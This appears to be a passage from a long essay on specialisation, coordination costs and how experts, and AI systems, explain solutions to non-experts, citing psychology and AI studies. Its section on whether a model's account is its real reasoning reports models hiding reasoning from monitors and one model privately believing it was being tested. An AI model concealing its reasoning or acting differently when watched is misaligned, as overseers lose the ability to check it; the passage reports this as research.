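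Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that the difficulty of coordinating specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market does. Adam Smith had argued that market size is the limit, because a village can't support a full-time maker of door hinges. But a large city has many paediatricians, and enough patients that each could specialise further. Becker and Murphy think people stop dividing work when the extra difficulty of combining it outweighs the gain from narrower skills.

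In their model, each member of a team of n specialists produces B(n) − C(n), where B is the benefit of specialising and C is the output lost to coordination. Both rise as the team grows. For example, B could be 12√n and C could be k(n − 1), where k is the output each member loses for every additional member.

| Cost per additional member, k | Best team size | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|
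| 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 |

This calculation doesn't include the number of customers. Doubling the coordination cost from 1 to 2 cuts the best team size from 36 specialists to 9, and at a coordination cost of 6, one worker should do everything.

AI systems that hand work to one another have coordination costs too. If a planning agent writes 20,000 tokens of notes and five specialists each have to read them, the specialists process 100,000 tokens before starting their own work. Becker and Murphy also count conflicts of interest as a coordination cost, and such conflicts would arise if the specialists belonged to different companies.

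Some of this coordination should be easier for machines than for people. An agent can pass on its complete records in a second, and agents built from the same base model are likely to interpret an instruction in the same way. This would favour larger teams of narrower specialists. But machines may also benefit less from specialising, because a company can copy a model's training, unlike a person's. Becker and Murphy's argument doesn't establish which effect will be larger.

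It does help predict where specialists will remain in use. Rosenblat mentions Terminus-4B, a small model that runs terminal commands for a larger one without making the results worse. The larger model can specify the task in a line or two and read the outcome, so k is small. In a disputed insurance claim, the medical facts, the policy wording and the chance of a lawsuit all affect one another, so k is large and a general system would probably do the job more cheaply.

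### Which results would favour each position

The three forecasts about the form of advanced AI imply different results from training experiments and from comparisons on real work.

| Forecast | Training experiments | Comparisons on real work |
|---|---|---|
| One general system | Developers can keep adding domains without lowering scores in the others | New general models overtake specialists, and the specialists' savings don't cover the cost of building them |
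| Separate specialised systems | Scores fall as developers add domains, even in the largest models | Specialists built from the newest base models keep beating the newest general models |
| An assembly of specialists | Specialists keep an advantage in their own parts of a job | Teams of specialists do whole jobs better or more cheaply, including the cost of handing work over |

Cheng and colleagues' mixed training fits the forecast of one general system, but only for six domains and fairly small models. QUEEN's rating fits the forecast of specialised systems, and the comparison would be easy to repeat with each new general model. If a later model reached a chess rating of 2700 without special training, that would be strong evidence of transfer.

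## How experts explain complex tools, and what shared background allows

Specialists who hand work to one another have to explain it, which is part of the coordination cost that Becker and Murphy described. The problem is larger when doctors and engineers explain a tool to someone outside their field. Psychologists have run experiments on such explanations since the 1960s, and the results give some idea of how much a generalist human can learn from someone who already understands the subject.

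### What speaker and listener share

People explain something new by connecting it to something the listener already knows. According to *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025), they depend on common ground, which includes shared knowledge, shared assumptions and what people can see around them. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, did much of the research on common ground.

It isn't enough for two people to know the same fact. Suppose a surgeon and a patient both know that there is a steel pin in the patient's knee, but the surgeon thinks nobody has told him. She won't simply mention "the pin", although he would have understood her. To share the fact fully, both must know it, both must know that both know it, and so on without end. Among n people, the first four steps alone contain

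n + n² + n³ + n⁴

separate statements, which is 30 for two people and 11,110 for ten. Nobody works through such a list. On an account that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, people rely on some event that they all know about, such as yesterday's conversation about the pin.

Clark uses the term "personal common ground" for what people share through joint experience. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two doctors who have never met can talk about a myocardial infarction without defining it. A doctor and a lawyer may share only a community as broad as "English speakers", so the doctor can't rely on most of their working vocabulary.

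Ordinary sentences also depend on this background. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes an experiment in which people read that Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car, and then that the beer was warm. They took about a fifth of a second longer to read the second sentence than when the first had mentioned beer, because they had to infer that the picnic supplies included beer. They could do this quickly because they knew about picnics. Someone who has never heard of resonance and reads that a scanner's coils shift the resonant frequency can't infer what the sentence leaves out, however long they look at it.

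### Finding out whether the listener has understood

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the work that both people in a conversation do to establish that the listener has understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asked a woman whether she and her husband had a car, but stumbled over the last word. She repeated "have a car?" and answered no only after he confirmed it.

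Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive signs of understanding rather than assuming it until something goes wrong. A listener can show understanding by nodding, continuing to pay attention or giving a suitable reply. The reply is usually the best evidence because a misunderstanding will show in it. When Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr Jones, Chico asks where he should meet him, which reveals a mistake that a nod would have hidden. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) point out in *Referring as a collaborative process* that a listener who lets the conversation continue may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand.

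People aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes", in Clark and Brennan's phrase. They also try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask about anything unclear. This saves time in conversation but doesn't work in a manual or a radio report, where nobody can interrupt. A chemistry lecturer has some of the same difficulty, because a lecture pitched at the best-prepared students will lose the others.

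### How descriptions get shorter

Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs measured how much effort common ground saves. Two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures on cards. One student, the director, described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order. They did this six times, with a new order each time.

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair of students who needed 54 words between them to identify a figure the first time, 11 the third time and four the sixth time. One student began by describing someone who seemed to be trying to climb stairs, with one foot far above the other, and her partner asked about a diamond on the right. By the end she only had to say "stair climber". Those two words were enough because her partner remembered the information in the original 54.

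The general pattern is strong beyond that one pair and figure. In the 1992 experiment, the average time for all 12 figures fell from 340 seconds in the first round to 49 in the sixth. The director then did the task with a second partner, who had spent the first six rounds in one of four ways, with eight groups for each.

| What the second partner had been doing | Director's words per figure, last round with first partner | Director's words per figure, first round with second partner |
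|---|---|---|
| Sitting silently beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watching and listening by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Listening in the room without seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Doing an unrelated task elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 |

People who had only listened gained nothing from it, and directors used even more words with them than with people who knew nothing. Watching by video helped, but less than sitting beside the director, even though both gave the same information. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that directors couldn't be sure what someone in another room had taken in.

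In *References in conversations between experts and novices* (1987), Ellen Isaacs and Clark gave pairs of people a similar task with pictures of New York landmarks. Only some of them knew the city. Participants worked out almost immediately how much their partners knew. Those who knew the city adjusted their use of names and descriptions accordingly, and their less knowledgeable partners picked up some of the names.

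All these listeners only had to identify something. They already knew what stairs and buildings were, so the directors never had to teach them a new concept. Explaining how a machine works is harder because the listener may not know the concepts needed to follow the description.

### Why experts misjudge their listeners

New Yorkers could tell quickly whether a partner recognised a building, but experts seem to be much worse at judging how long a beginner will need to learn something. In a 1999 experiment, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long a first-time mobile phone user would take to learn tasks such as saving and deleting a voicemail message. The more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the time, according to OpenSesame, a training company. Hinds called this the curse of expertise.

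Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, had experts and beginners explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better on the same task, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field. Abstract explanations may therefore be more useful when the listener will have to deal with new cases.

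*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reports a different cause for the curse from the one psychologists sometimes give, which is that experts can't set their own knowledge aside. In the first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered each question, saw the correct answer and estimated what share of other students would know it without studying. A separate group of 100 students answered the average question correctly 44% of the time.

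In the first round, participants got 43% of the answers right and estimated that 53% of other students would know them. By the third round, they got 88% right and their average estimate had risen to 57%. They also became slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones: the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Both changes were small, given that participants had doubled their own scores. Participants already overestimated others in the first round, but they had seen each answer once before estimating.

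Tullis and Feder think that people can tell a question is hard when they struggle with it, and that learning the answer removes this clue. By the third round, participants answered in 4.2 seconds on average, down from 10.6, so they could no longer infer much about other people from their own experience. They sensibly relied on it less but had nothing better to use. When participants saw the answers without having to answer first, their estimates stopped getting worse from round to round, but seeing the answers still made them expect too much of others.

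This would explain why earlier researchers had found that warning experts about the bias, or paying them to avoid it, doesn't help much. An expert who has forgotten what is difficult needs information about the listener. People don't always realise this. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) found that participants valued extra information even when it cost them money and made them worse at predicting how uninformed people would do. Feedback about how those people had done reduced the mistake.

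### Why listeners misjudge themselves

Listeners are also often wrong about whether they have understood an explanation, so an expert can't reliably check by asking them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

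The illusion was much weaker for procedures such as baking biscuits. People have a fair idea of whether they can follow a recipe, perhaps because they have tried, but few ever have to explain how a lock works. Rozenblit and Keil also suspected that people who can see a device's parts mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

Watching an expert can create a similar illusion about skills. In six experiments with 2,225 people, Kardas and O'Brien (2018, *Easier Seen Than Done*) found that watching a skill many times made people more confident but no better at it. The table shows results for people who watched a short video either once or 20 times.

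| Task | Predicted result, watched once | Predicted result, watched 20 times | Actual result, watched once | Actual result, watched 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (points out of 100) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalking (rating from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze backwards (% match) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences in actual performance could all easily have been due to chance. In another experiment, on pulling a cloth from under a set of dishes, people who read instructions for a minute were hardly more confident than those who read them for five seconds, so the effect may be specific to watching. Holding the pins after watching someone juggle made people more realistic about their own ability.

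The experiments tested physical skills and didn't require anyone to understand a mechanism. Even so, both kinds of overconfidence are a problem for grounding, because people stop explaining once both of them believe that the listener has understood. An expert who expects too much and a listener who feels that everything is clear can stop before the listener has understood. The expert would learn more about the listener's understanding by asking them to predict what the machine will do next.

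### How to use a tool, when it fails and why it works

People who want a tool explained may want to know how to use it, when it fails or why it works. A driver can learn to use a car's brakes without learning that they fade when they overheat, and can learn that without knowing anything about friction.

A list of known failures isn't enough for someone to follow a solution, because it covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. In *Modeling Expertise in Troubleshooting and Reasoning About Simple Electric Circuits*, White and Frederiksen describe a computer system that teaches people to find electrical faults in cars. It uses a model of what causes what to explain how a circuit behaves, both when it works and when something in it has broken. A student with such a model can at least try to diagnose a fault that nobody has shown her.

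A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner is a good example of a tool that many people use and few could explain. It makes pictures of soft tissue, such as the cartilage in a knee. The body contains a lot of hydrogen, mostly in water and fat, and the nucleus of each hydrogen atom behaves like a tiny spinning magnet. In a strong magnetic field, these nuclei respond to radio waves of one particular frequency,

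f = 42.6 × B

where f is in millions of cycles a second and B is the strength of the field in tesla. In a typical 1.5-tesla scanner, f is about 64 million cycles a second. The scanner sends out a pulse at this frequency, and the nuclei then give off a faint radio signal of their own.

Extra coils make the field slightly stronger on one side of the knee than on the other. If the field differs by 0.001 tesla between two points ten centimetres apart, the frequencies of their signals differ by about 43,000 cycles a second. A computer can separate the frequencies and work out where along that line each signal came from. The scanner uses related methods for the other directions. The signal also fades at different rates in different tissues, which lets the computer show cartilage and muscle in different shades.

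### A physicist, a nurse and a patient

Suppose a radiographer has to explain the scanner to three people. One is a physicist who works on lasers and has never been in a hospital scanner room. Another is a nurse who often prepares patients for scans and remembers her school science. The last is a patient with a sore knee who has forgotten his school science. The table lists what each would have to learn.

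| Explanation | Physicist | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to use it | Safety questions to ask patients; how to position a knee | Settings on the control desk | What to take off; how long to keep still |
| When it fails | Which implants are unsafe; how a spoiled picture can look like an injury | How metal distorts a picture | Which implants are unsafe; how metal and movement spoil a picture |
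| Why it works | How the extra coils mark position; how signals fade in different tissues | Nuclear spin; resonance; separating frequencies; how the extra coils mark position; how signals fade in different tissues | Atomic nuclei; magnetic field strength; frequency; radio waves; nuclear spin; resonance; separating frequencies; how the extra coils mark position; how signals fade in different tissues |

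Which listener is best prepared depends on the explanation. The physicist knows almost everything he needs to understand why the scanner works, but the nurse is much less likely to let someone with an unsafe implant into the room.

The patient can learn his part in using the scanner in a minute or two. He has to take off anything metal, lie still and squeeze a rubber bulb if he needs help. The things that can go wrong take longer to explain, but he can learn them one at a time. He can remember that movement blurs the picture without knowing anything about implants. The ideas that explain why the scanner works depend on one another, so he can't skip them as freely. He needs to know what a frequency is to understand resonance, and he needs to understand resonance to see what the extra coils are for.

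Once the patient knows why the scanner works, though, he can work out some of its failures himself. A steel pin distorts the magnetic field around it. The computer infers position from frequency, which depends on the field, so it will draw the nearby tissue in the wrong place. The nurse may know from experience that pictures look warped around a pin, but the patient could also predict that a stronger distortion would warp them more.

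### What makes the explanation long

The time an explanation takes depends on the explainer's skill and on how much the listener lacks. A crude model is

time = c + m × t

where m is the number of missing concepts, t is the time needed to teach each one, and c is the time needed to put them together. A better explainer has a smaller t. Counting the concepts in the bottom row of the table, the physicist lacks two, the nurse five and the patient nine. Suppose c is 10 minutes, an ordinary explainer needs 15 minutes for each concept and an excellent one needs 10.

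| Listener | Missing concepts | Ordinary explainer | Excellent explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 2 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Nurse | 5 | 85 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Patient | 9 | 145 minutes | 100 minutes |

The excellent explainer needs longer with the patient than the ordinary one needs with the nurse or the physicist. These times are invented, and real concepts vary a great deal in difficulty, but the point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If one listener lacks several times as many concepts as another, their explainer would have to be several times faster to finish in the same time.

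In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, one set of directors took 304 seconds to get through the figures the first time with their first partner, and 48 seconds the sixth time. When they switched to a completely new partner, they took 196 seconds. The directors still had their own practice, so it accounts for at most 108 of the 256 seconds they had saved. They lost the other 148 along with a partner who shared their descriptions and had also practised the task. These times come from eight groups describing shapes, so the split could be quite different for a scanner.

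Skill still matters, because a good explainer can find out what the listener doesn't know before starting, and can leave out concepts the listener doesn't need. An expert who overestimates what the listener knows will skip a necessary concept, and the rest of the explanation may then make no sense. But even with a skilled explainer, the patient can't understand resonance without learning what a frequency is.

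### Where analogies stop working

Analogies seem to let experts explain a tool to people who lack the technical concepts. A radiographer can tell a patient that the hydrogen nuclei in his body are like compass needles and that the MRI scanner is a giant magnet that lines them up. The explanation takes a few seconds because the patient already knows what a compass does.

Comparing nuclei to compass needles gets him started, but it also suggests things about nuclei that are true only of compasses. A compass needle swings round fully even in the Earth's magnetic field, which is about 30,000 times weaker than a 1.5-tesla scanner's, so someone who relied on the analogy would wonder why hospitals pay for such powerful magnets. Hospitals need them because heat keeps the nuclei almost evenly divided between pointing along the field and pointing against it. Even in the scanner, the excess pointing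 along the field is only about five in a million. That excess grows with the strength of the field, so a stronger magnet gives a clearer signal.

Thinking of the scanner as a giant magnet can also be dangerous. A patient who does so will correctly expect a steel wrench to fly towards it, but he may also assume that copper wire is safe, because magnets don't attract copper. The scanner's radio pulses can drive a current through a loop of copper wire and burn the skin beneath it. The patient can't tell from what he knows of fridge magnets where the resemblance ends, unless somebody who knows the physics tells him.

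An explainer can correct an analogy each time it misleads, for instance by adding that this magnet also sends out radio waves, which can heat metal. After enough corrections, the patient has learned a good deal of physics and hardly needs the analogy.

### When explaining becomes training

At that point the radiographer is training the patient. The nine concepts might take an afternoon to describe, but a patient who has heard a description of resonance may still be unable to use the idea. *Translating the learning sciences into practice*, a guide for people who teach medical researchers, divides mastery of a complex skill into learning the component skills, combining them fluently and knowing when to apply them. The physicist did all of this years ago as a student, so he can take in a short explanation of MRI.

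A patient could take a physics course, but people often have to decide before they could finish one. A hospital manager who oversees scanners, drugs, software and building work can't study physics, pharmacology, computing and engineering before every decision.

How much a person needs to know about a medical scanner depends on the decision she is making. To book patients onto it, she only needs to know how people use it. To write safety rules, she also needs to know when it fails, and she can get that from a list if she trusts whoever wrote it. But if a patient is burned in a way that isn't on the list, she will need somebody who knows why the scanner works.

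## What happens when AI systems explain their solutions to people

A hospital manager who wants to know why an MRI scanner works can ask a physicist. When a machine finds a solution that no person has found, there may be no expert to ask, and any explanation would have to come from a machine. A few experiments have measured whether people learn from such explanations.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

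AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many of the concepts that human players use inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

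AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, and it explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a set of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the list of numbers for the preferred continuation, z⁻ is the list for the worse one, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the lists are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second number may record whatever makes the preferred continuation better. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and the method favours weights that are mostly zero. Each set of weights is a candidate concept.

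The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and testing it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because these fitted human games at least as well as they fitted AlphaZero's games. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

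Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
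| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreated it to the same square. Later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six in total, but the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. Without that advance, White would have been losing after the trade.

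The results are encouraging but far from conclusive. If nobody had learned anything and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all four would still have risen one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players this strong already look for such moves.

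The choice of participants limits the result even more, because the researchers wanted people for whom AlphaZero's ideas were only just out of reach. Hardly anyone but a top player would qualify, since a casual player lacks hundreds of concepts and a world champion may lack only one. The study therefore shows that the best human experts can probably learn something new from a specialised system, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a generalist could.

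It is also unclear how well the grandmasters followed the ideas. The researchers couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture it. Finding the right move in a new position is good evidence of skill, but nobody tested whether the grandmasters could say when an idea would fail or teach it to a weaker player.

### Ultra-strong machine learning

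In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems partly by what they do for people. In his scheme, a weak system gets better at a task as it sees more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system has to make people better at the task than they would become by studying the data alone. Researchers measure this with two groups, who both take a test on new problems:

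effect = average score with explanations − average score without

Some earlier systems met the ultra-strong standard, but experts had to write explanation templates for each new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations instead.

Their task was to find the faulty part of an electrical circuit in as few tests as possible. A specialised system called Hopper learned a strategy for this in the form of short logical rules. The best test splits the possible faults in half. If p is the share of possible faults on the smaller side of the split, the information gained, in bits, is

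H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If eight faults are equally likely, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information on average, compared with 0.54 bits for a test that separates one fault from the other seven.

Language models translated Hopper's rules into plain English, and a panel of language models rated the explanations. On two older tasks, the panel rated the machine-written explanations higher than the templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. Human experts then checked the explanations for the circuit task and found that some highly rated ones were seriously wrong because they did not account for the circuit's structure. The experts chose correct explanations for the trial.

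The researchers analysed results from 144 people, of whom 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short ones by an expert. Everyone then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy is useful each time. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on any of the three. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, only the expert's explanations helped with circuits, but this is weak evidence because it was one of several exploratory comparisons.

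The language models were from early 2025, and current ones would probably write better explanations. The mismatch between the AI ratings and the human results is more worrying. Ai and colleagues suggest that the AI panel gave higher ratings to full, well-organised explanations, while people learned more from a brief statement of the main rule. Reading a long explanation can take more effort than working out the answer. If companies use AI grades to improve their systems' explanations, the grades could rise without people learning any more.

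### Who understands the work of an AI agent

At work, people mostly use AI to get tasks done, and any understanding they gain is a by-product. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent for half an hour. The participants, who were data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers, had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

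The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute. Without guidance, the agent invented one from the same facts it then used for prediction. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as a leaver and then "discover" that long hours predict leaving. The resulting model appears to be over 90% accurate but is worthless. Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of them noticed it.

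Afterwards the researchers asked participants how their model worked. Data science experts averaged 51% on these questions, compared with 22% for the others. By the end of their sessions, seven participants were trying to understand the model and learning how it worked, and five of those seven were experts. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time to read what they produced.

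Working to understand the task also left people less time to finish it. The people who understood their work best had completed 30% of it on average, while the rest had completed 76%. Two designers finished everything and scored zero on understanding. Another designer spent the session asking the agent sensible questions, built nothing, and afterwards couldn't recall the details of the answers. Half an hour wasn't long enough for him to learn the statistics he lacked, even with the agent's help.

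Ma and colleagues studied few people, all from one company, and relied on participants' ratings of their own expertise. Participants would presumably have finished more with a longer deadline. An agent designed to teach, rather than to complete the work, might also have done better. Still, the results fit the finding from earlier experiments on human explainers that listeners who already know the field need much less explanation.

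### New words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words so that people and machines have a larger shared vocabulary before any particular explanation begins. Its premise is that people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to share one. For instance, a model's concept of a "good" answer may differ from a person's in ways that the familiar word hides.

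They tried this on a language model by adding words to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent each new word. One new word let users control the length of an answer, and another produced more varied answers. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and using it in prompts helped show people what the model preferred.

Hewitt and colleagues think new words would be useful even if people could always describe a new concept at length with existing ones. They point out that life would be awkward without the word "house". A short word is also easy to combine with others, as in "houseboat". They also disagree with the view that machines' concepts will come to match ours as models improve. They expect the concepts to diverge once machines outperform people, because a superhuman system must know something that people don't.

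A new word saves time only after both sides know what it means. The students with the abstract figures could rely on "stair climber" only after a much longer first description. Hewitt and colleagues concede that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. Their first two words also convey human ideas to the machine, which is easier than conveying the machine's ideas to people. For a generalist, a word for one of AlphaZero's ideas would be one more technical term to learn.

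### Systems that keep track of the listener

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model should work out what the user knows and adjust its explanation during a conversation. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, introduce one new concept, and set puzzles just beyond the player's level. Such a system could avoid the curse of expertise because it would rely on a record of the player's mistakes instead of guessing what the player knows.

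Nobody has built this tutor, and Kim and colleagues say it would be hard to evaluate because the player's replies shape the explanation, so each person would receive a different one. They also say that a conversation may leave out important facts about the model and may be the wrong tool if the model is trying to deceive people.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific rule for deciding what a machine should explain. People usually ask for an explanation because the machine has surprised them, so they must disagree with it about something or lack some fact that it has. The explanation should address that disagreement or supply the missing fact.

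In one example, a household robot puts a birthday cake outside and its owner asks why. "The cake has to stay cool" is true but doesn't help, because the owner knew that and expected to find the cake in the fridge. The helpful answer is that the cake is too big for the fridge. To find that answer, the robot would keep a record of the current situation, its general rules, facts about the owner and their past conversations. If the owner had measured the fridge with the robot that morning, the cake's size would be a poor guess at what the owner didn't know, and the robot might instead mention that the patio is colder than usual.

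This works well when one fact is missing. The patient who wanted to know why a scanner works lacked nine concepts, some of which depended on others, so identifying them would only be the first step. Spillner and colleagues also designed their method for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules. A neural network has no list of reasons that a robot could compare with its owner's.

### Reading a network that has no language

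AlphaZero and AlphaFold can't explain their solutions in words. A specialised network like these may contain the reason for its answer, but people have to extract it from the numbers inside the network.

Neural networks may be easier to understand than researchers thought. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the research company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons, the small units that make up a network, have a job that people can identify. The belief that networks are hopelessly tangled came partly from an old image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that made sense. In newer designs, he says, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He studied both image and language models, so his claim doesn't depend on a network being able to talk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the essay a solid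 contribution that is overstated in places, and doesn't think it means researchers will soon solve the problem of understanding networks.

Even if Cammarata is right, somebody still has to recognise what each neuron responds to. Anyone can recognise a cat's face, but a neuron in a protein network might respond to a pattern that only a structural biologist could name, or that nobody has named yet. People who knew what every neuron does would still have to work out how millions of them combine.

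Two leading laboratories no longer make complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

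### Whether a model's account is its real reasoning

A general language model can explain its answers in words, but the words may not describe what produced those answers. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler (the software that turns a program into instructions for a computer) and, separately, for training a machine-learning model. He measured how often the models' choices worked and how often their explanations were correct.

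In the job where the models could observe little of what caused the results, their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. In the job where they could observe much more, their success rate was the lower of the two, by 30 points. The explanations sounded equally sensible in both jobs. Two kinds of job are too few to show how common the problem is, but the results do mean that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model knows why its answer works.

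Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems to show more directly how they reach their answers, but it is becoming less useful for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

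An explanation of a solution doesn't always have to describe how the machine found it. A lecturer can teach a theorem with a simpler proof than the discoverer's, and students will still learn why the theorem is true. Similarly, someone who wants to understand a new treatment for ageing needs a correct account of the treatment. The machine's actual reasoning matters more when people have only its judgement to rely on, as when a model rejects a loan application. It also matters when people suspect that the model is hiding something.

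Researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the second is trained to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly.

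When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. This check mattered because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so in principle the two copies could settle on a private code in which "blue" meant something else. Lindsey thinks it has become more urgent to improve and test tools that inspect a model's internal activity, because models may put less of their thinking into words.

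### A general system as interpreter

A general AI system might be able to explain the solutions of specialised systems that can't explain themselves. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes language models as interfaces between scientists, scientific software, databases and laboratory equipment. He notes that most AI systems in science still automate a single task, so an interface would have many systems to connect. ChemCrow, an early example of such an interface, gives a language model access to specialist chemistry tools.

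Operating a specialised system is easier than explaining it. An interpreter that saw only AlphaZero's chosen move could invent a plausible reason for it, as a human commentator might. It would do better to experiment, for example by putting Black's pawn in the queen sacrifice back on its original square and having AlphaZero re-evaluate the position. If White went from winning to losing, the interpreter could say with some confidence that the sacrifice depends on the pawn's position. A chess player could repeat the experiment to check this explanation without having to trust the interpreter.

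Real interpreters have had mixed results so far. The chess system QUEEN played far better than general models but used chess concepts less accurately in its explanations. Other models rated the explanations from Hopper's interpreters highly, but people didn't learn from them. An interpreter also has to know a great deal about both the subject and the listener, so a world of specialised systems that generalists could follow would probably need at least one general system.

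Using another AI system to check the interpreter raises the same problem with the checker. In the circuit study, two of the three models on the panel had also written explanations, as had the model that judged QUEEN's. A checker from a different company would be more independent, but it might have the same preference for long, impressive answers.

A better check, based on Michie's ultra-strong standard, would be to have one group of people read the interpreter's explanations and another group go without them, then ask both to predict what the specialised system does in new cases. If the first group did no better, the explanations would have failed, however convincing they sounded. The people running the test wouldn't have to understand the specialised system or trust the interpreter.

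This check works poorly for rare failures. Suppose an explanation gives the right prediction in 99% of cases. It would get through 50 randomly chosen cases without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Yet a person who relied on it would be wrong about exactly the cases in which the solution fails. To find those cases in a reasonable number of tries, somebody has to guess where the explanation is likely to be wrong, and in chess or medicine that usually takes an expert.

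## Checking a solution without following it

People who can't tell when a machine's solution would fail may still be able to establish that it is correct.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone has to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633. One way is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn. The first that works is 89, the 24th prime. Someone who is given the answer can check it in seconds by multiplying 89 by 97.

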